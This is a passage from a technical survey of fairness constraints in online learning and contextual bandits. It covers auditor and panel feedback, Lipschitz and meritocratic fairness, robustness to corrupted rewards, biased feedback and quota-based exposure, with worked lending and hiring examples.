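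The lender handles an objection by adding invented records to its data. Suppose the auditor objects that applicant 1 had a 0.8 chance of approval and applicant 2 only 0.4. The lender adds C copies of applicant 1, labelled as defaulting, and C copies of applicant 2, labelled as repaying. Its rule has an expected error of 0.8 on each copy of applicant 1 and 0.6 on each copy of applicant 2, so the records add 1.4C expected errors. If both applicants had had a 0.6 chance, the same records would have added only 1.0C. Any standard online learning method designed to reduce errors will therefore narrow the gap without a separate fairness constraint.

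C has to be large enough for an objection to outweigh any gain in accuracy. Bechavod and colleagues set it to at least (k + 1)/ε, where ε is the difference between the auditor's tolerance and the stricter tolerance that the benchmark rule has to meet. With five applicants per round and ε = 0.1, each objection adds 120 invented records to five real ones. If the lender uses exponential weights, the method behind Hedge, with N candidate rules, the bound is

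(C + k) √(T ln N)

both for regret and for the number of rounds with a violation. With 1,000 candidate rules, the second bound is larger than the number of rounds until T reaches about 29,000.

The bound on violations also depends on an assumption missing from the first version of the work. The combined loss counts both errors and objections, so fewer errors can offset more objections. In rounds without violations, the lender may be using rules that are more accurate than any rule that would have been fair in every round. If it avoids enough errors this way, its combined regret can stay low even though violations keep occurring at a steady rate. The corrected theorem assumes that some fair rule would have done at least as well as the lender in the rounds without violations. Bechavod and colleagues argue that this is plausible when rounds resemble one another, because a rule that treats one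 round's applicants fairly will then probably treat the next round's fairly too. It is less plausible for a lender whose applicants change with the seasons.

They also prove a guarantee for people who never apply in the same round, provided all applicants are drawn independently from one population. If the lender averages the rules it used over T rounds, the averaged rule exceeds the auditor's tolerance by more than λ on at most a fraction λ of random pairs of people. λ shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), so it is 0.1 at 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

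### Panels, disagreement and bias

People who distrust a lender may also distrust a single auditor appointed to check it. In *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, Bechavod and Roth (2022) replace the single auditor with a panel, which objects to a pair if at least a share γ of its members do. At γ = 1 the panel objects only if every member does, and at a low enough γ one member's objection is enough.

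A panel is no harder to learn from than one person. Suppose five auditors put the distance between two applicants at 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, and γ is 0.6, so three objections are enough for the panel to report the pair. If the lender gives the applicants chances of 0.70 and 0.45, a difference of 0.25, the first three auditors object and the panel reports the pair. Ignoring the tolerance, the panel reports this pair exactly when the third-strictest auditor objects, whatever rule the lender uses. One member's distance likewise determines whether the panel reports any other pair, though that member may be a different auditor.

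The resulting distances can be inconsistent even when each auditor is consistent. For example, three auditors might vote by majority on which of the applicants A, B and C are alike. One thinks that only A and B are alike, another thinks that only B and C are alike, and the third thinks that all three are alike. The majority then considers A like B and B like C, but A unlike C. A lender that treats A like B and B like C must also treat A like C, although two of the three auditors consider them different. The algorithm still works in this case because it does not need the distances to satisfy the triangle inequality.

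Bechavod and Roth also allow for one-sided feedback by changing how the lender counts errors. An approval counts as 0 if the applicant repays and 1 if the applicant defaults, and every refusal counts as ½, so the lender never needs to know what would have happened to the people it refused. Approval is still better than refusal for someone who would repay and worse for someone who would default, but by ½ instead of 1. Because every difference is halved, the best rule is unchanged.

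*Monotone Individual Fairness*, by Bechavod (2024), extends the result to any voting rule that treats each pair separately and never lets an extra objection cancel a report. For example, a panel of five might report a pair if its chair objects or if any four members do. One member still decides each pair, though which one depends on the voting rule. But a member without a veto must now list every pair they object to. If each member names only one, they may all name different pairs and miss another that they all object to.

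Bechavod also adjusts the weight on fairness during the run, instead of fixing it in advance, to keep gains in accuracy from masking fairness violations. The table compares how the bounds grow with T.

| Work | What the lender learns about fairness | Outcomes it sees | Regret | Rounds with violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillen and colleagues | Every unfair pair | The chosen applicant's | √T | log T |
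| Bechavod and colleagues | One unfair pair | Everyone's | √T | √T, with the extra assumption |
| Bechavod and Roth | One pair that a panel objects to | Approved applicants' | T^(4/5) | T^(4/5) |
| Bechavod | One pair reported under a monotone voting rule | Everyone's | √T | T^(3/4) |
| Bechavod | One pair reported under a monotone voting rule | Approved applicants' | T^(2/3) | T^(5/6) |

At T = 10,000 and ignoring constants, T^(4/5) is about 1,600 and T^(5/6) about 2,200, so the newer method seems to allow more violations under one-sided feedback. However, the T^(4/5) algorithm keeps a separate weight for every candidate rule, which is impractical when there are millions. Bechavod and Roth's version for large sets of rules has bounds of order T^(41/45), or about 4,400. Bechavod's method also lets the lender trade regret against violations. With full feedback, for example, accepting regret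 of order T^(3/4) brings violations down to order T^(5/8), or about 320.

Panels deal with disagreement better than with bias. Bechavod and Roth recommend them because every human auditor has implicit biases, and a well-chosen panel can dilute any one member's biases, but not a bias that most members share. If four auditors out of five wrongly believe that two groups are very different, a majority panel will let the lender treat them very differently and will report no violations. This would count as a success under the theorems, which measure regret against rules that the panel accepts. Giving every member a veto would make the fifth auditor's objections count, but also those of an auditor with eccentric views.

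An auditor can object that two people's chances are too far apart, but not that they are too close together. A lender that refuses everyone will therefore never receive an objection, and an overly strict auditor pushes the lender towards giving everyone the same chance.

### Why a smooth rule is harder to learn than a cutoff

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, take the distances as known and study the other difficulty. Their lender chooses between two options for each applicant, and the expected reward of each option is an unknown linear function of the applicant's features. If p(x) is the chance of approval for file x, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1, the rule in each round must satisfy

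|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for all possible files x and x′. This is the familiar Lipschitz condition with a slope limit L. It is global, meaning that it covers files that nobody has submitted yet, whereas an auditor compares only the people who apply in a given round. The lender may still change the whole rule between rounds.

For example, a lender might see only one score per applicant, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. A loan to an applicant with score x earns x − 0.5 units on average, and a refusal earns nothing. Without a fairness constraint, the lender earns the most by approving everyone above 0.5. With L = 2, the best fair rule approves an applicant with probability p(x) = 0.5 + 2(x − 0.5), limited to values between 0 and 1.

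| Score | Chance of approval with a sharp cutoff | Chance of approval with L = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 |

Everyone with a score between 0.25 and 0.75, half of all applicants, now faces a lottery. Over 10,000 applicants, the lender earns about 1,146 units instead of 1,250, so fairness reduces its earnings by about 8 per cent. Xue and colleagues proved that, once L is large enough, this loss falls in proportion to 1/L². A larger L narrows the randomised zone and also reduces the average loss from each mistake inside it, because the people affected are closer to the cutoff. Doubling L to 4 would reduce the loss in the example from 104 units to 26.

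In general, the randomised zone can extend up to 1/L from the cutoff. In the example it extends only half as far because applicants are spread evenly on both sides. The best fair rule depends on this spread as well as on who repays. If many more people scored just above 0.5 than just below it, the lender would do better to shift the slope towards lower scores and approve most people at the cutoff.

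A smooth rule is harder to learn because the lender has to find the right chance of approval along the cutoff. With one score, the cutoff is a single point. With two features it is a line, and the best chance may vary along it. With d features it has d − 1 dimensions. Xue and colleagues show that the chances along the cutoff determine an optimal rule everywhere else, because from there the chance should rise on the profitable side and fall on the other as fast as L allows. But the lender still has to learn the chances along the cutoff, which takes a lot of data when the cutoff has many dimensions.

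They propose two algorithms. The first, a greedy one, is for features that vary continuously:

1. Toss a fair coin for every applicant in an opening phase, whose length is of order √(T log T).
2. Estimate how the reward of each option depends on the features.
3. Use a linear program to find the most profitable fair chances for the applicants seen so far, and extend them to all possible files.
4. Follow this rule until the number of rounds has doubled, then return to step 2.

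After the opening phase, the algorithm does not need to set aside rounds for exploration, because fairness already requires it to randomise near the cutoff and it therefore keeps collecting data on both options. This can fail when features take only a few values, because there may be no applicants in the randomised zone. The second algorithm therefore acts, like UCB1, on the most favourable reward estimates that are still plausible. The range of plausible estimates has a limited number of corners and the best combination is always at a corner, so for d features the algorithm needs 4(d + 1)² linear programs per update, or 100 with four features.

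Both algorithms satisfy the constraint in every round. Their regret, up to logarithmic factors, is of order √T with up to three features, and of order

√T + T^((d−2)/(d−1))

with four or more. At T = 10,000 the second term is about 460 for four features and 3,600 for ten, compared with 100 for √T, all before constants. This regret is measured against the best fair rule, so it comes on top of the price of fairness.

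Xue and colleagues also proved that no algorithm meeting the constraint in every round can achieve a better rate in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. In the proof, the profitability of each file is fixed, and only the number of applicants on each side of the cutoff varies slightly from one small area to another. Each variation changes which chances are best in its own area, and the lender has to detect them all. The limit therefore applies even to a lender that knows exactly how profitable every applicant is. The proof covers only values of L below 1 and distances that sum the differences across features, so it does not apply to the example above. With this distance, the same L also restricts the lender less as features are added. Two people who differ by 0.1 on each of ten features are 1 unit apart, so L = 1 would let the lender approve one with probability 1 and the other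 with probability 0.

The worst case did not appear in Xue and colleagues' ordinary simulations. Even with four features, regret grew roughly as √T, probably because the simulated applicants were spread symmetrically and the best chance at the cutoff was ½ everywhere. To produce the worst case, they built a population with three continuous features and a six-level category whose frequencies varied from place to place. Regret then grew as about T^0.65, close to the predicted T^(2/3).

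They also ran the greedy algorithm on two public data sets, treating each prediction as a choice between two options. After processing, Adult has 43,303 census records, with income above $50,000 as the outcome, and Jobs has 73,462, with employment status as the outcome. Over 32,768 rounds, averaged across 50 runs, relaxing L from 0.25 to 4 raised accuracy from 74.31 to 76.76 per cent on Adult and from 54.01 to 57.47 per cent on Jobs. These figures include the opening phase, in which the algorithm decided by coin toss for about 1,240 people.

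A loss of two or three percentage points is small, but the tests were easier because Xue and colleagues compressed the 12 features of Adult and the 11 of Jobs into three, which keeps both data sets out of the range where the slower rate applies. They measured similarity by the distance between compressed records, which reflects how the records vary statistically. No auditor had confirmed that people who are close by this measure deserve similar treatment.

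### Equal chances and unequal outcomes

Applicants at 0.49 and 0.51 now have almost the same chance of a loan, but if the lender makes a separate random draw for each, they receive different answers about half the time. In 23 per cent of cases, the weaker applicant is approved and the stronger one refused, which could never happen with a sharp cutoff. In return, the applicant at 0.49 gains a real chance of approval. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their condition equalizes chances, not results. A refused applicant may not be reassured by a random draw that nobody saw.

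Part of this problem comes from how the lender makes the draw. If both people apply in the same round, the lender can draw one number between 0 and 1 and approve everyone whose chance of approval exceeds it. Each applicant's chance stays the same, but the two now get different answers only 4 per cent of the time, when the number falls between 0.48 and 0.52. The stronger applicant is also never rejected when the weaker one is approved. Bechavod and Roth's algorithm similarly draws one rule at random in each round and applies it to all k applicants.

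The same trick defeats the purpose of the constraint if a lender draws one number on its first day and uses it for good. The lender would then have a sharp cutoff somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and would treat everyone near it just as abruptly as before. Yet it would still satisfy the constraint, because all applicants had the required smooth chances before the draw. The constraint protects applicants much more when the lender draws a new number each round, but a condition on chances alone does not require this.

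An auditor needs to see the chances themselves. Suppose the lender tosses a coin to choose between two rules, one that approves A and refuses B and one that does the reverse. A and B have equal chances, but an auditor who saw only the chosen rule would object every time. Bechavod and Roth proved that this can happen, so their algorithm for large sets of rules estimates the chances it gives applicants by drawing T sample rules in each round. Bechavod's method for full feedback needs on the order of 1/α² samples per round, up to logarithmic factors, where α is the auditor's tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 100 samples per round instead of 10,000. Applicants see only their own result, so they depend on the auditor to tell them whether their chances were fair.

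## Never favouring a weaker candidate while merit is uncertain

Merit fairness needs neither an auditor nor a distance between files, because it compares the k applicants in a round only by their expected rewards. Joseph and colleagues give the condition a small allowance for misleading data. Let pᵢ be applicant i's chance of getting the loan in a given round, and fᵢ the reward the lender can expect from that applicant. An algorithm is *δ-fair* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every pair of applicants in every round satisfies

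pᵢ > pⱼ only if fᵢ > fⱼ

With δ = 0.01, there is at most a 1 per cent chance that the lender will favour an applicant over a rival who is at least as good at any point in the run. The lender does not have to favour the better applicant, so a lottery with equal chances always satisfies the condition. The lender also does not have to approve the same share of each group.

### A fair policy that is slow to learn

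A lender that already knew every applicant's expected reward would lose no profit by accepting this constraint. Its most profitable policy would be to pick the best applicant in each round, choosing at random when several are equally good, and that policy is perfectly fair.

While the lender is still learning, UCB1 can favour an arm just because the lender has hardly tried it. A good applicant from a familiar background can then lose to a worse one from an unfamiliar background. Merit fairness forbids this, and it also forbids preferring applicants because they are familiar. Until the lender has evidence that one applicant is better, both must have the same chance of being chosen.

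Joseph and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called FairBandits. In its simplest version, the lender has sorted applicants into k categories, and one applicant from each category appears in every round. Each category has a fixed but unknown average reward between 0 and 1. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Keep a confidence interval for the average reward of each category. At the start every category is active and every interval runs from 0 to 1.
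2. Find the active category whose interval reaches highest.
3. Treat two categories as *linked* if their intervals overlap, and as *chained* if a series of links connects them. Permanently drop every category that is not chained to the one found in step 2.
4. Pick one of the remaining categories at random, with equal chances.
5. Observe the reward and update the interval of the category picked.

Suppose three candidates have the intervals [0.20, 0.45], [0.40, 0.65] and [0.60, 0.85]. Candidate 3 is clearly better than candidate 1, because the bottom of its interval, 0.60, is above the top of candidate 1's, 0.45. But candidates 1 and 2 might both be worth 0.42, so the lender cannot favour either of them over the other. Candidates 2 and 3 might both be worth 0.62, so they too must have equal chances. All three must therefore have a chance of one third, even though the lender knows that candidate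 3 is better than candidate 1.

If the true values are in the middle of the intervals, the lender earns 0.525 per round on average instead of 0.725. The chain breaks when the intervals extend less than 0.10 from their centres instead of 0.125. In FairBandits, the radius after n trials of a category and t rounds in total is

√(ln((πt)² / 3δ) / 2n)

With δ = 0.01, it reaches 0.125 after about 670 trials of each category and 0.10 after about 1,100. The lender therefore keeps drawing lots for roughly 3,300 rounds before it can pick candidate 3 every time.

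### Why the cost grows with the cube of the number of candidates

Longer chains make the problem worse. After t rounds, each category that is still active has had about t/k trials, so its interval is roughly √(k/t) wide. A chain of k such intervals, laid almost end to end, can stretch k times as far. The worst category in the lottery may therefore be about k√(k/t) below the best. Adding this up over all rounds gives the regret bound that Joseph and colleagues proved, which up to logarithmic factors is of order

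√(k³T)

Without the fairness constraint, the corresponding rate is √(kT). With 10 categories and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 3,160 with the constraint and 316 without it, before constants and logarithms. The fair bound also carries a factor of √(ln(Tk/δ)), which is about 4 here if δ = 0.01. This factor makes the fair bound larger than the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing at this point.

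A better algorithm would not help much, because Joseph and colleagues proved that with k categories, any fair algorithm can have a constant loss per round for on the order of k³ rounds. A lender without the fairness constraint needs only on the order of k rounds before its average loss starts to fall. For 10 categories, that is on the order of 1,000 rounds instead of 10, and for 50 categories, 125,000 instead of 50.

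Their proof builds a ladder of categories. The average reward of category i is either 1/3 + i/(3k) or 1/3 + (i + 1)/(3k), with equal probability, so the upper value for each category is the lower value for the next one. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Any two neighbouring categories have exactly the same average with probability 1/4. The lender must give them equal chances until the data have made this very unlikely.
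2. The two possible averages of a category differ by only 1/(3k). To tell them apart, the lender needs on the order of k² observations of that category.
3. Until then, every category must have the same chance as its neighbours, and so all k must have the same chance.
4. With equal chances, each category receives only one observation in every k rounds. Collecting k² observations of each therefore takes on the order of k³ rounds.

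Meanwhile the lottery earns at most about 1/2 per round, while the best category is worth at least 2/3.

The proof uses only ties between neighbours, so the lower bound holds even if the condition protects only applicants of exactly equal merit. Learning is slow because of uncertainty about who is equal. It would be just as slow under a definition that allowed some favouring of slightly weaker candidates over stronger ones but required equal chances for equals.

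### Learners that have to admit ignorance

When applicants have files, the loss from requiring fairness depends on how hard it is to know that a prediction is right. Joseph and colleagues linked this to an older model of learning called KWIK, for "knows what it knows". A KWIK learner must answer every question with either a prediction accurate to within ε or "I don't know". After an "I don't know", it sees an outcome. Its performance measure is the largest number of "I don't know" answers it may have to give.

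A lender can build a fair algorithm by running one KWIK learner for each population of applicants. Whenever any learner outputs "I don't know", the lender picks among all k applicants at random. When every learner makes a prediction, the lender puts an interval of ±ε around each prediction and chains the intervals as before.

The conversion also works in reverse, so we can use a fair algorithm with low regret to predict how an applicant will do. We enter the applicant in imaginary contests against rivals of known worth, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. If the algorithm favours the applicant over a rival worth 0.5 but favours a rival worth 0.6 over the applicant, fairness implies that the applicant's worth lies between the two. If it gives the applicant equal chances against several of these rivals, it has not yet learnt enough, and we answer "I don't know". The algorithm incurs regret in such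 contests because the applicant cannot be exactly as good as two rivals of different worth, so an algorithm with low regret can produce only a limited number of these answers.

This requirement causes problems even for some very simple rules. Suppose an applicant repays if and only if they have every attribute on a list, such as a degree, a clean driving record and no past default, and the lender does not know which of d yes-or-no attributes are on the list. Applicants arrive in order of how many attributes they have, starting with the fewest, and none of them repays. No earlier default rules out the possibility that the next applicant has exactly the attributes on the list. If a rival who is certain to repay applies in the same round, the fair lender must therefore give both the same chance, whereas a lender without the constraint would choose the rival.

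For rules of this kind, Joseph and colleagues showed that a fair algorithm can have regret of order 2^d, where d is the number of attributes, if it allows only a very small probability of unfairness. Their algorithm without the fairness constraint has regret of order k²d, where k is the number of applicants per round. With 20 attributes and two applicants per round, these are about a million and 80, ignoring constant factors.

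Linear rules are much easier. If expected reward is a weighted sum of d features, with separate weights for each of k populations, known KWIK methods give a fair algorithm whose regret over T rounds is of order T^(4/5)k^(6/5)d^(3/5). This bound is still large in practice. With four populations and ten features, it falls below the number of rounds only after about 4 million rounds, ignoring logarithms.

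### Pools of any size

In the model so far, each population sends exactly one applicant per round and the lender picks exactly one of them. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) drops both assumptions. Up to k people may apply in each round, from any mix of backgrounds, and the fairness condition protects every individual without reference to groups. All applicants share one linear rule, and the lender may pick one person, a fixed number m, or as many as it likes.

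To fill m places, the algorithm sorts the chains from highest to lowest and accepts whole chains until the next one does not fit. It fills the remaining places by lottery within that chain. If there are five places, and the top chain has two people and the second has four, it accepts both people in the top chain and draws three of the four in the second, who each have a 75 per cent chance of being accepted.

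If there is no limit on places, the algorithm needs no lottery. It accepts everyone chained to a person whose interval reaches above zero, which with high probability includes every applicant from whom the lender can expect a profit. It also accepts some unprofitable applicants. For example, if one applicant's expected profit lies between −0.10 and 0.10 units and another's between −0.30 and −0.05, the intervals overlap and both get loans, even though the lender expects to lose money on the second.

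For a single pick, the regret is of order dk√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Comparing this with the earlier result requires encoding separate weights for k populations, which raises the bound to dk²√T. With four populations and ten features, this bound falls below the number of rounds after about 25,600 rounds, compared with 4 million for the earlier bound.

Joseph and colleagues call their condition "weakly meritocratic" because it forbids the lender from favouring the worse candidate but does not require favouring the better one. They also considered tolerating a small share of unfair rounds, but rejected this because those rounds could all affect one small population. An ordinary algorithm like UCB has the same weakness. Its share of unfair rounds shrinks over time, but the number of people who see a less qualified rival succeed can still be large.

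With infinitely many options, a chain can become impossible to break. If the options form a shape with corners and the reward is linear, the best option is at a corner. A fair algorithm can choose at random from the whole shape until it identifies that corner, which takes longer the closer the second-best corner is in reward. A circle has no corners, and every point on it has neighbours that are almost equally good. The chain therefore runs all the way round, and any fair algorithm has to choose at random forever.

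### Fixed arms and random contexts

A more recent result looks far more favourable. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies platforms that distribute work or attention among a fixed set of sellers, advertisers or workers, which is the recipient model. Our lender fits this model when it passes customer enquiries to K brokers. It may give one broker a better chance than another of receiving an enquiry only if the first broker's expected reward for that enquiry is higher. This must hold for every possible enquiry, including kinds that never come in.

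Zhang and Wang proved that when expected rewards are linear in the features of the enquiry, the minimax regret (the best worst-case rate any policy can achieve) rises from order log T to order log² T. At T = 10,000, these are about 9 and 85, ignoring constant factors.

Their algorithm starts with a random phase whose length is of order log T. It uses those data to set aside brokers who are clearly worse for a given enquiry, then chains the rest using all the data so far. A rough calculation explains the rate. After t rounds, the lender can rank two brokers reliably only if their expected rewards differ by more than about √(log T / t). Enquiries on which they are closer than this make up a share of the same order, and drawing lots on such an enquiry loses an amount of the same order. The expected loss in round t is therefore about (log T)/t, which adds up to log² T over the run. A lender without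 the constraint follows whichever estimate is higher. Its estimates are typically off by about 1/√t, so it loses about 1/t per round, or log T in total. The fair lender's extra factor of log T arises because it must be almost certain before it favours anyone.

Three assumptions make this possible:

- Enquiries come independently from one fixed distribution with continuous features. In the 2016 model, an adversary may choose the files and present only those that are hardest to rank.
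- Near-ties are rare. The probability that two brokers differ by a positive amount no greater than ρ is at most proportional to ρ. On the ladder in the 2016 proof there are no features, so the same near-ties come back in every round.
- Each broker is the best by a clear margin for some share of enquiries, which keeps data on every broker coming in. On the ladder, most categories are never the best.

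The rates also measure different things. Log² T describes how regret grows with the number of rounds when the number of brokers is fixed, whereas the 2016 lower bound describes what happens as the number of candidates increases. The constants that log² T leaves out may depend heavily on the number of brokers, so the newer result is reassuring for a lender with three specialised brokers but probably not for one with 50 similar brokers. The theorem does not cover a broker who is second best at everything.

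Zhang and Wang also cover rewards that follow smooth curves instead of straight lines. In this case, fairness raises the regret by at most powers of log T, under further assumptions on how the curves separate.

### Manipulated feedback

Chaining makes preferential treatment depend on evidence, which gives people a reason to tamper with it. Zhang and Wang consider an attacker who can alter the observed rewards by a total of C over the whole run. The attacker knows the true rewards and sees each enquiry and the chosen broker before deciding what to alter.

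Suppose two brokers are equally good at handling small-business loans, but somebody files false complaints about one of them in the first weeks. The algorithm rates this broker as worse, stops sending small-business enquiries there, and so never collects the data that would correct the mistake. The other broker is just as good, so the lender's profits do not suffer, and someone who monitors only profit or regret will not notice the problem.

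Zhang and Wang proved that this can happen to their algorithm for smooth rewards when two arms are tied over a region of contexts. An attacker whose budget grows only as a power of log T can make the number of unfair decisions grow in proportion to T without changing the order of the regret bound. Other attacks with budgets of similar size also make the regret grow in proportion to T, in both the smooth and the linear case, so they would be visible in the lost reward.

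They address this by requiring more evidence. In the linear case, the lender lengthens the random phase in proportion to C and widens the margin for ranking two brokers by an amount proportional to C/t. This restores fairness and gives regret of order log² T + C, which is the best possible rate. However, the lender has to know C, the attacker's budget, in advance, and attackers do not disclose it.

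Zhang and Wang ran a simulation with ten arms, 10,000 rounds and a budget of 200, and attacked five of the arms. The original fair algorithm performed substantially worse under attack, while the robust version had much lower regret and made fewer unfair decisions than the methods without protection. They gave the robust version the correct budget, so the simulation does not test what happens when the lender underestimates it.

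### When the measure of merit is itself biased

Ordinary prejudice, like deliberate false complaints, can distort rewards, and its effect need not be confined to a small budget. Suppose an employer learns how good its recruits are from supervisors' ratings, and supervisors mark one group down by 0.10. A member of that group who is worth 0.72 gets an average rating of 0.62, while a rival from another group who is worth 0.68 is rated accurately. Merit fairness based on these ratings forbids giving the better candidate a higher chance. More data make this worse, because the two have equal chances only while their intervals overlap. Once the employer can tell 0.62 from 0.68, it may reject the better candidate every time.

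Joseph and colleagues allow a separate rule for each population, which corrects for features that mean different things in different groups, but not for biased outcomes. In their paper on larger pools, they acknowledge that the definition assumes an accurate link between features and true quality, and is not guaranteed to correct for past inequities or biased data.

One reply is to compare people only with members of their own group. Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues (2022), in *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits*, define a candidate's *relative rank* as the share of the candidate's own group with an expected reward no higher than theirs. A policy is *group meritocratic fair* if it always picks the candidate with the highest relative rank. Suppose a lender expects a profit of $900 from an applicant who ranks above 70 per cent of group A, and $700 from one who ranks above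 90 per cent of group B. Under this policy the lender must pick the applicant from B, although ordinary merit fairness would forbid favouring that applicant.

Unlike merit fairness, this definition does not let the lender draw lots when it is unsure, so no learner can satisfy it in every round. Grazzi and colleagues therefore measure *fair regret*, the total shortfall in relative rank. Picking the applicant from A in the example would add 0.20 to this total. Their algorithm uses the first half of its data to estimate how features predict rewards and the files from the second half to estimate how rewards are distributed within each group. It then picks the candidate with the highest estimated rank. With K groups and d features, its fair regret is of order K³ + √(dT), up to logarithmic factors.

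The algorithm needs no separate exploration phase because ranking candidates within their groups already spreads selections across groups. Relative ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of rewards in a group, so if one candidate from each group applies in every round, each group's candidate is equally likely to be selected. The proof requires rewards to vary continuously and candidates from different groups to be independent.

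Ranking candidates within their groups gives the groups equal chances even if the differences between them are real. Grazzi and colleagues show that fair regret and ordinary regret often conflict, and that a policy that keeps one low can make the other grow in proportion to T. Their case for ranking is most convincing when rewards have no common scale, as when a university compares researchers from disciplines with very different citation habits. Loan repayments have a common scale, so the case for ranking borrowers this way depends on why the groups differ.

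In a 2022 experiment with US census data, ten candidates from the six largest ethnic groups appeared in each round, and the reward was an estimate of income. The algorithm selected about the same percentage of the candidates from each group. Two methods that maximised reward selected smaller percentages from four of the six groups. Because income was the only measure of merit, the experiment cannot show whether those four groups' lower rewards reflected bias.

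Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *Group Fairness in Bandits with Biased Feedback*, try to remove the bias instead of avoiding comparisons between groups. Their lender sees a down payment soon after approving a loan, but learns about repayment only much later. They assume that the down payment is a biased signal for one group and that both groups have the same average true reward. The lender estimates an average for each group, given the applicant's features, and corrects an applicant from the affected group as follows:

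corrected estimate = individual estimate − own group's average + other group's average

If the averages for a certain kind of file are $1,000 in the affected group and $1,400 in the other, the algorithm adds the $400 difference to the estimate for anyone in the affected group with that kind of file, so it treats a $1,200 applicant as a $1,600 one. It then picks the candidate with the highest plausible corrected reward. It also chooses at random in round t with probability 1/t^(1/3), which comes to about 700 times in 10,000 rounds. Over T rounds, its regret measured in true rewards is of order T^(2/3).

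Schumann and colleagues compared this method with interval chaining in simulations. When they increased the bias, chaining chose the affected group less often and its true regret rose. When they increased the number of arms, its choices became more balanced, but only because it had too little information to tell the arms apart, so long chains made them nearly random. Regret again rose sharply.

The correction depends entirely on the assumption that the groups are equal. Early data cannot show whether a $400 gap in average down payments comes from a biased signal or a real difference between the groups. Schumann and colleagues also tested the method on household incomes in the Philippines and on COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The designated group's share of choices approached its share of the arms, but they could not calculate the true regret because they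 had no unbiased rewards for comparison. A lender could eventually check the assumption against repayments, but only for the people it had lent to.

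## Sharing selections by minimum quotas or in proportion to merit

Merit fairness lets a lender send every enquiry to one broker as soon as the data show that this broker is the best, however narrow the lead. Ordinary learning algorithms also end up sending almost every enquiry to the best broker. *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2021) uses an analysis of UCB1 in which an inferior arm gets at most about 8 ln T / Δ² rounds on average, where Δ is again its gap to the best arm. Suppose three brokers turn an enquiry into a sound loan 70, 50 and 40 per cent of the time, and each sound loan is worth one unit. Under UCB1, the second broker can expect at most about 2,770 of a million enquiries, and the third at most about 1,230.

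Always selecting the best arm raises little concern when the arms are page layouts, but workers, sellers and creators depend on being selected for their income. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, give the example of a website that promotes new albums on its front page. A bandit algorithm soon finds the album with the highest click rate and keeps showing it, even if others are almost as good, which may put deserving artists out of business. The platform can also suffer if sellers leave.

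### Guaranteed shares at every point in the run

Patil and colleagues give each arm i a quota rᵢ, the fraction of rounds it must receive. If Nᵢ(t) is the number of rounds it has received by round t, an algorithm is *α-fair* if every arm in every round satisfies

⌊rᵢt⌋ − Nᵢ(t) ≤ α

where the brackets mean rounding down. The slack α is the number of selections by which an arm may fall behind. The condition must hold in every possible run, not just on average, and it does not depend on the horizon.

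Their method, Fair-Learn, wraps around any bandit algorithm:

1. Before round t, work out how far each arm is behind its quota, rᵢ(t − 1) − Nᵢ(t − 1).
2. If any arm is behind by more than α, pick the one that is furthest behind.
3. Otherwise let the bandit algorithm choose.

Suppose each of the three brokers has a 20 per cent quota, α is 0 and the bandit algorithm always prefers broker 1. Broker 2 then gets enquiries 2, 7, 12 and so on, broker 3 gets enquiries 3, 8, 13 and so on, and broker 1 gets the rest. The proof requires the quotas to add up to less than 1 and each to be below 1/(k − 1) for k arms, which is one half for three brokers. In a simulation with 12 arms, three of which had quotas of 30 per cent, above that limit, the wrapper let an arm fall one selection further behind than α allows. Patil and colleagues conjecture that the wrapper never lets an arm fall further behind than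 that.

Over 1,000 enquiries, the best policy that meets the quotas sends 600 to broker 1 and 200 to each of the others. It earns 420 + 100 + 80 = 600 units, compared with 700 if broker 1 handled everything. The lender therefore gives up 100 units, 40 for broker 2's quota and 60 for broker 3's. This loss grows in proportion to T because the quotas apply throughout.

Quotas reduce earnings less for a lender that still has to find out which broker is best, since it would have tried the weaker brokers anyway. By a rough calculation that sets the upper ends of the three confidence intervals equal after 1,000 rounds, UCB1 without quotas would send broker 2 about 126 enquiries and broker 3 about 74, and earn about 653 units. The quotas reduce those earnings by about 53 units.

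Patil and colleagues measure regret against the best policy that meets the quotas, so their regret excludes this price. When the wrapper runs UCB1 and T is large enough, they prove that the regret is at most

(1 + π²/3) · Σᵢ Δᵢ

which is about 2.1 units in the example, however long the run. Regret can stay constant because the quotas pay for the exploration. A 20 per cent quota supplies data in proportion to T, while the number of trials needed to rule out an inferior broker grows only with ln T.

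The constant bound holds only when T is large enough that every inferior arm satisfies rᵢT − α ≥ 8 ln T / Δᵢ². With a 20 per cent quota, no slack and 1,000 rounds, this requires gaps of at least 0.53. The gaps in the example are 0.2 and 0.3, so the constant bound applies only from about 9,100 enquiries onwards. At 1,000 enquiries, the general bound is larger than the most the lender could lose.

The guarantee also applies to running totals, so an arm selected often early on can be selected rarely or not at all later. Patil and colleagues ran a simulation with five arms and quotas of 1 per cent. The second-best arm received only 9 of the 10,000 rounds between rounds 5,000 and 15,000, where 1 per cent would have been 100. This still met the guarantee, because the arm must have received at least 141 rounds by round 5,000, when its quota was only 50. UCB1 had needed that many trials to rule it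 out. A broker who has to pay rent every month could go out of business even while the lender was meeting its quota in every round.

### Quotas as debts

An earlier method by Li, Liu and Ji (2019), in *Combinatorial Sleeping Bandits with Fairness Constraints*, promises each arm its share only in the limit:

lim inf (1/T) Σₜ P(arm i is selected in round t) ≥ rᵢ, as T → ∞

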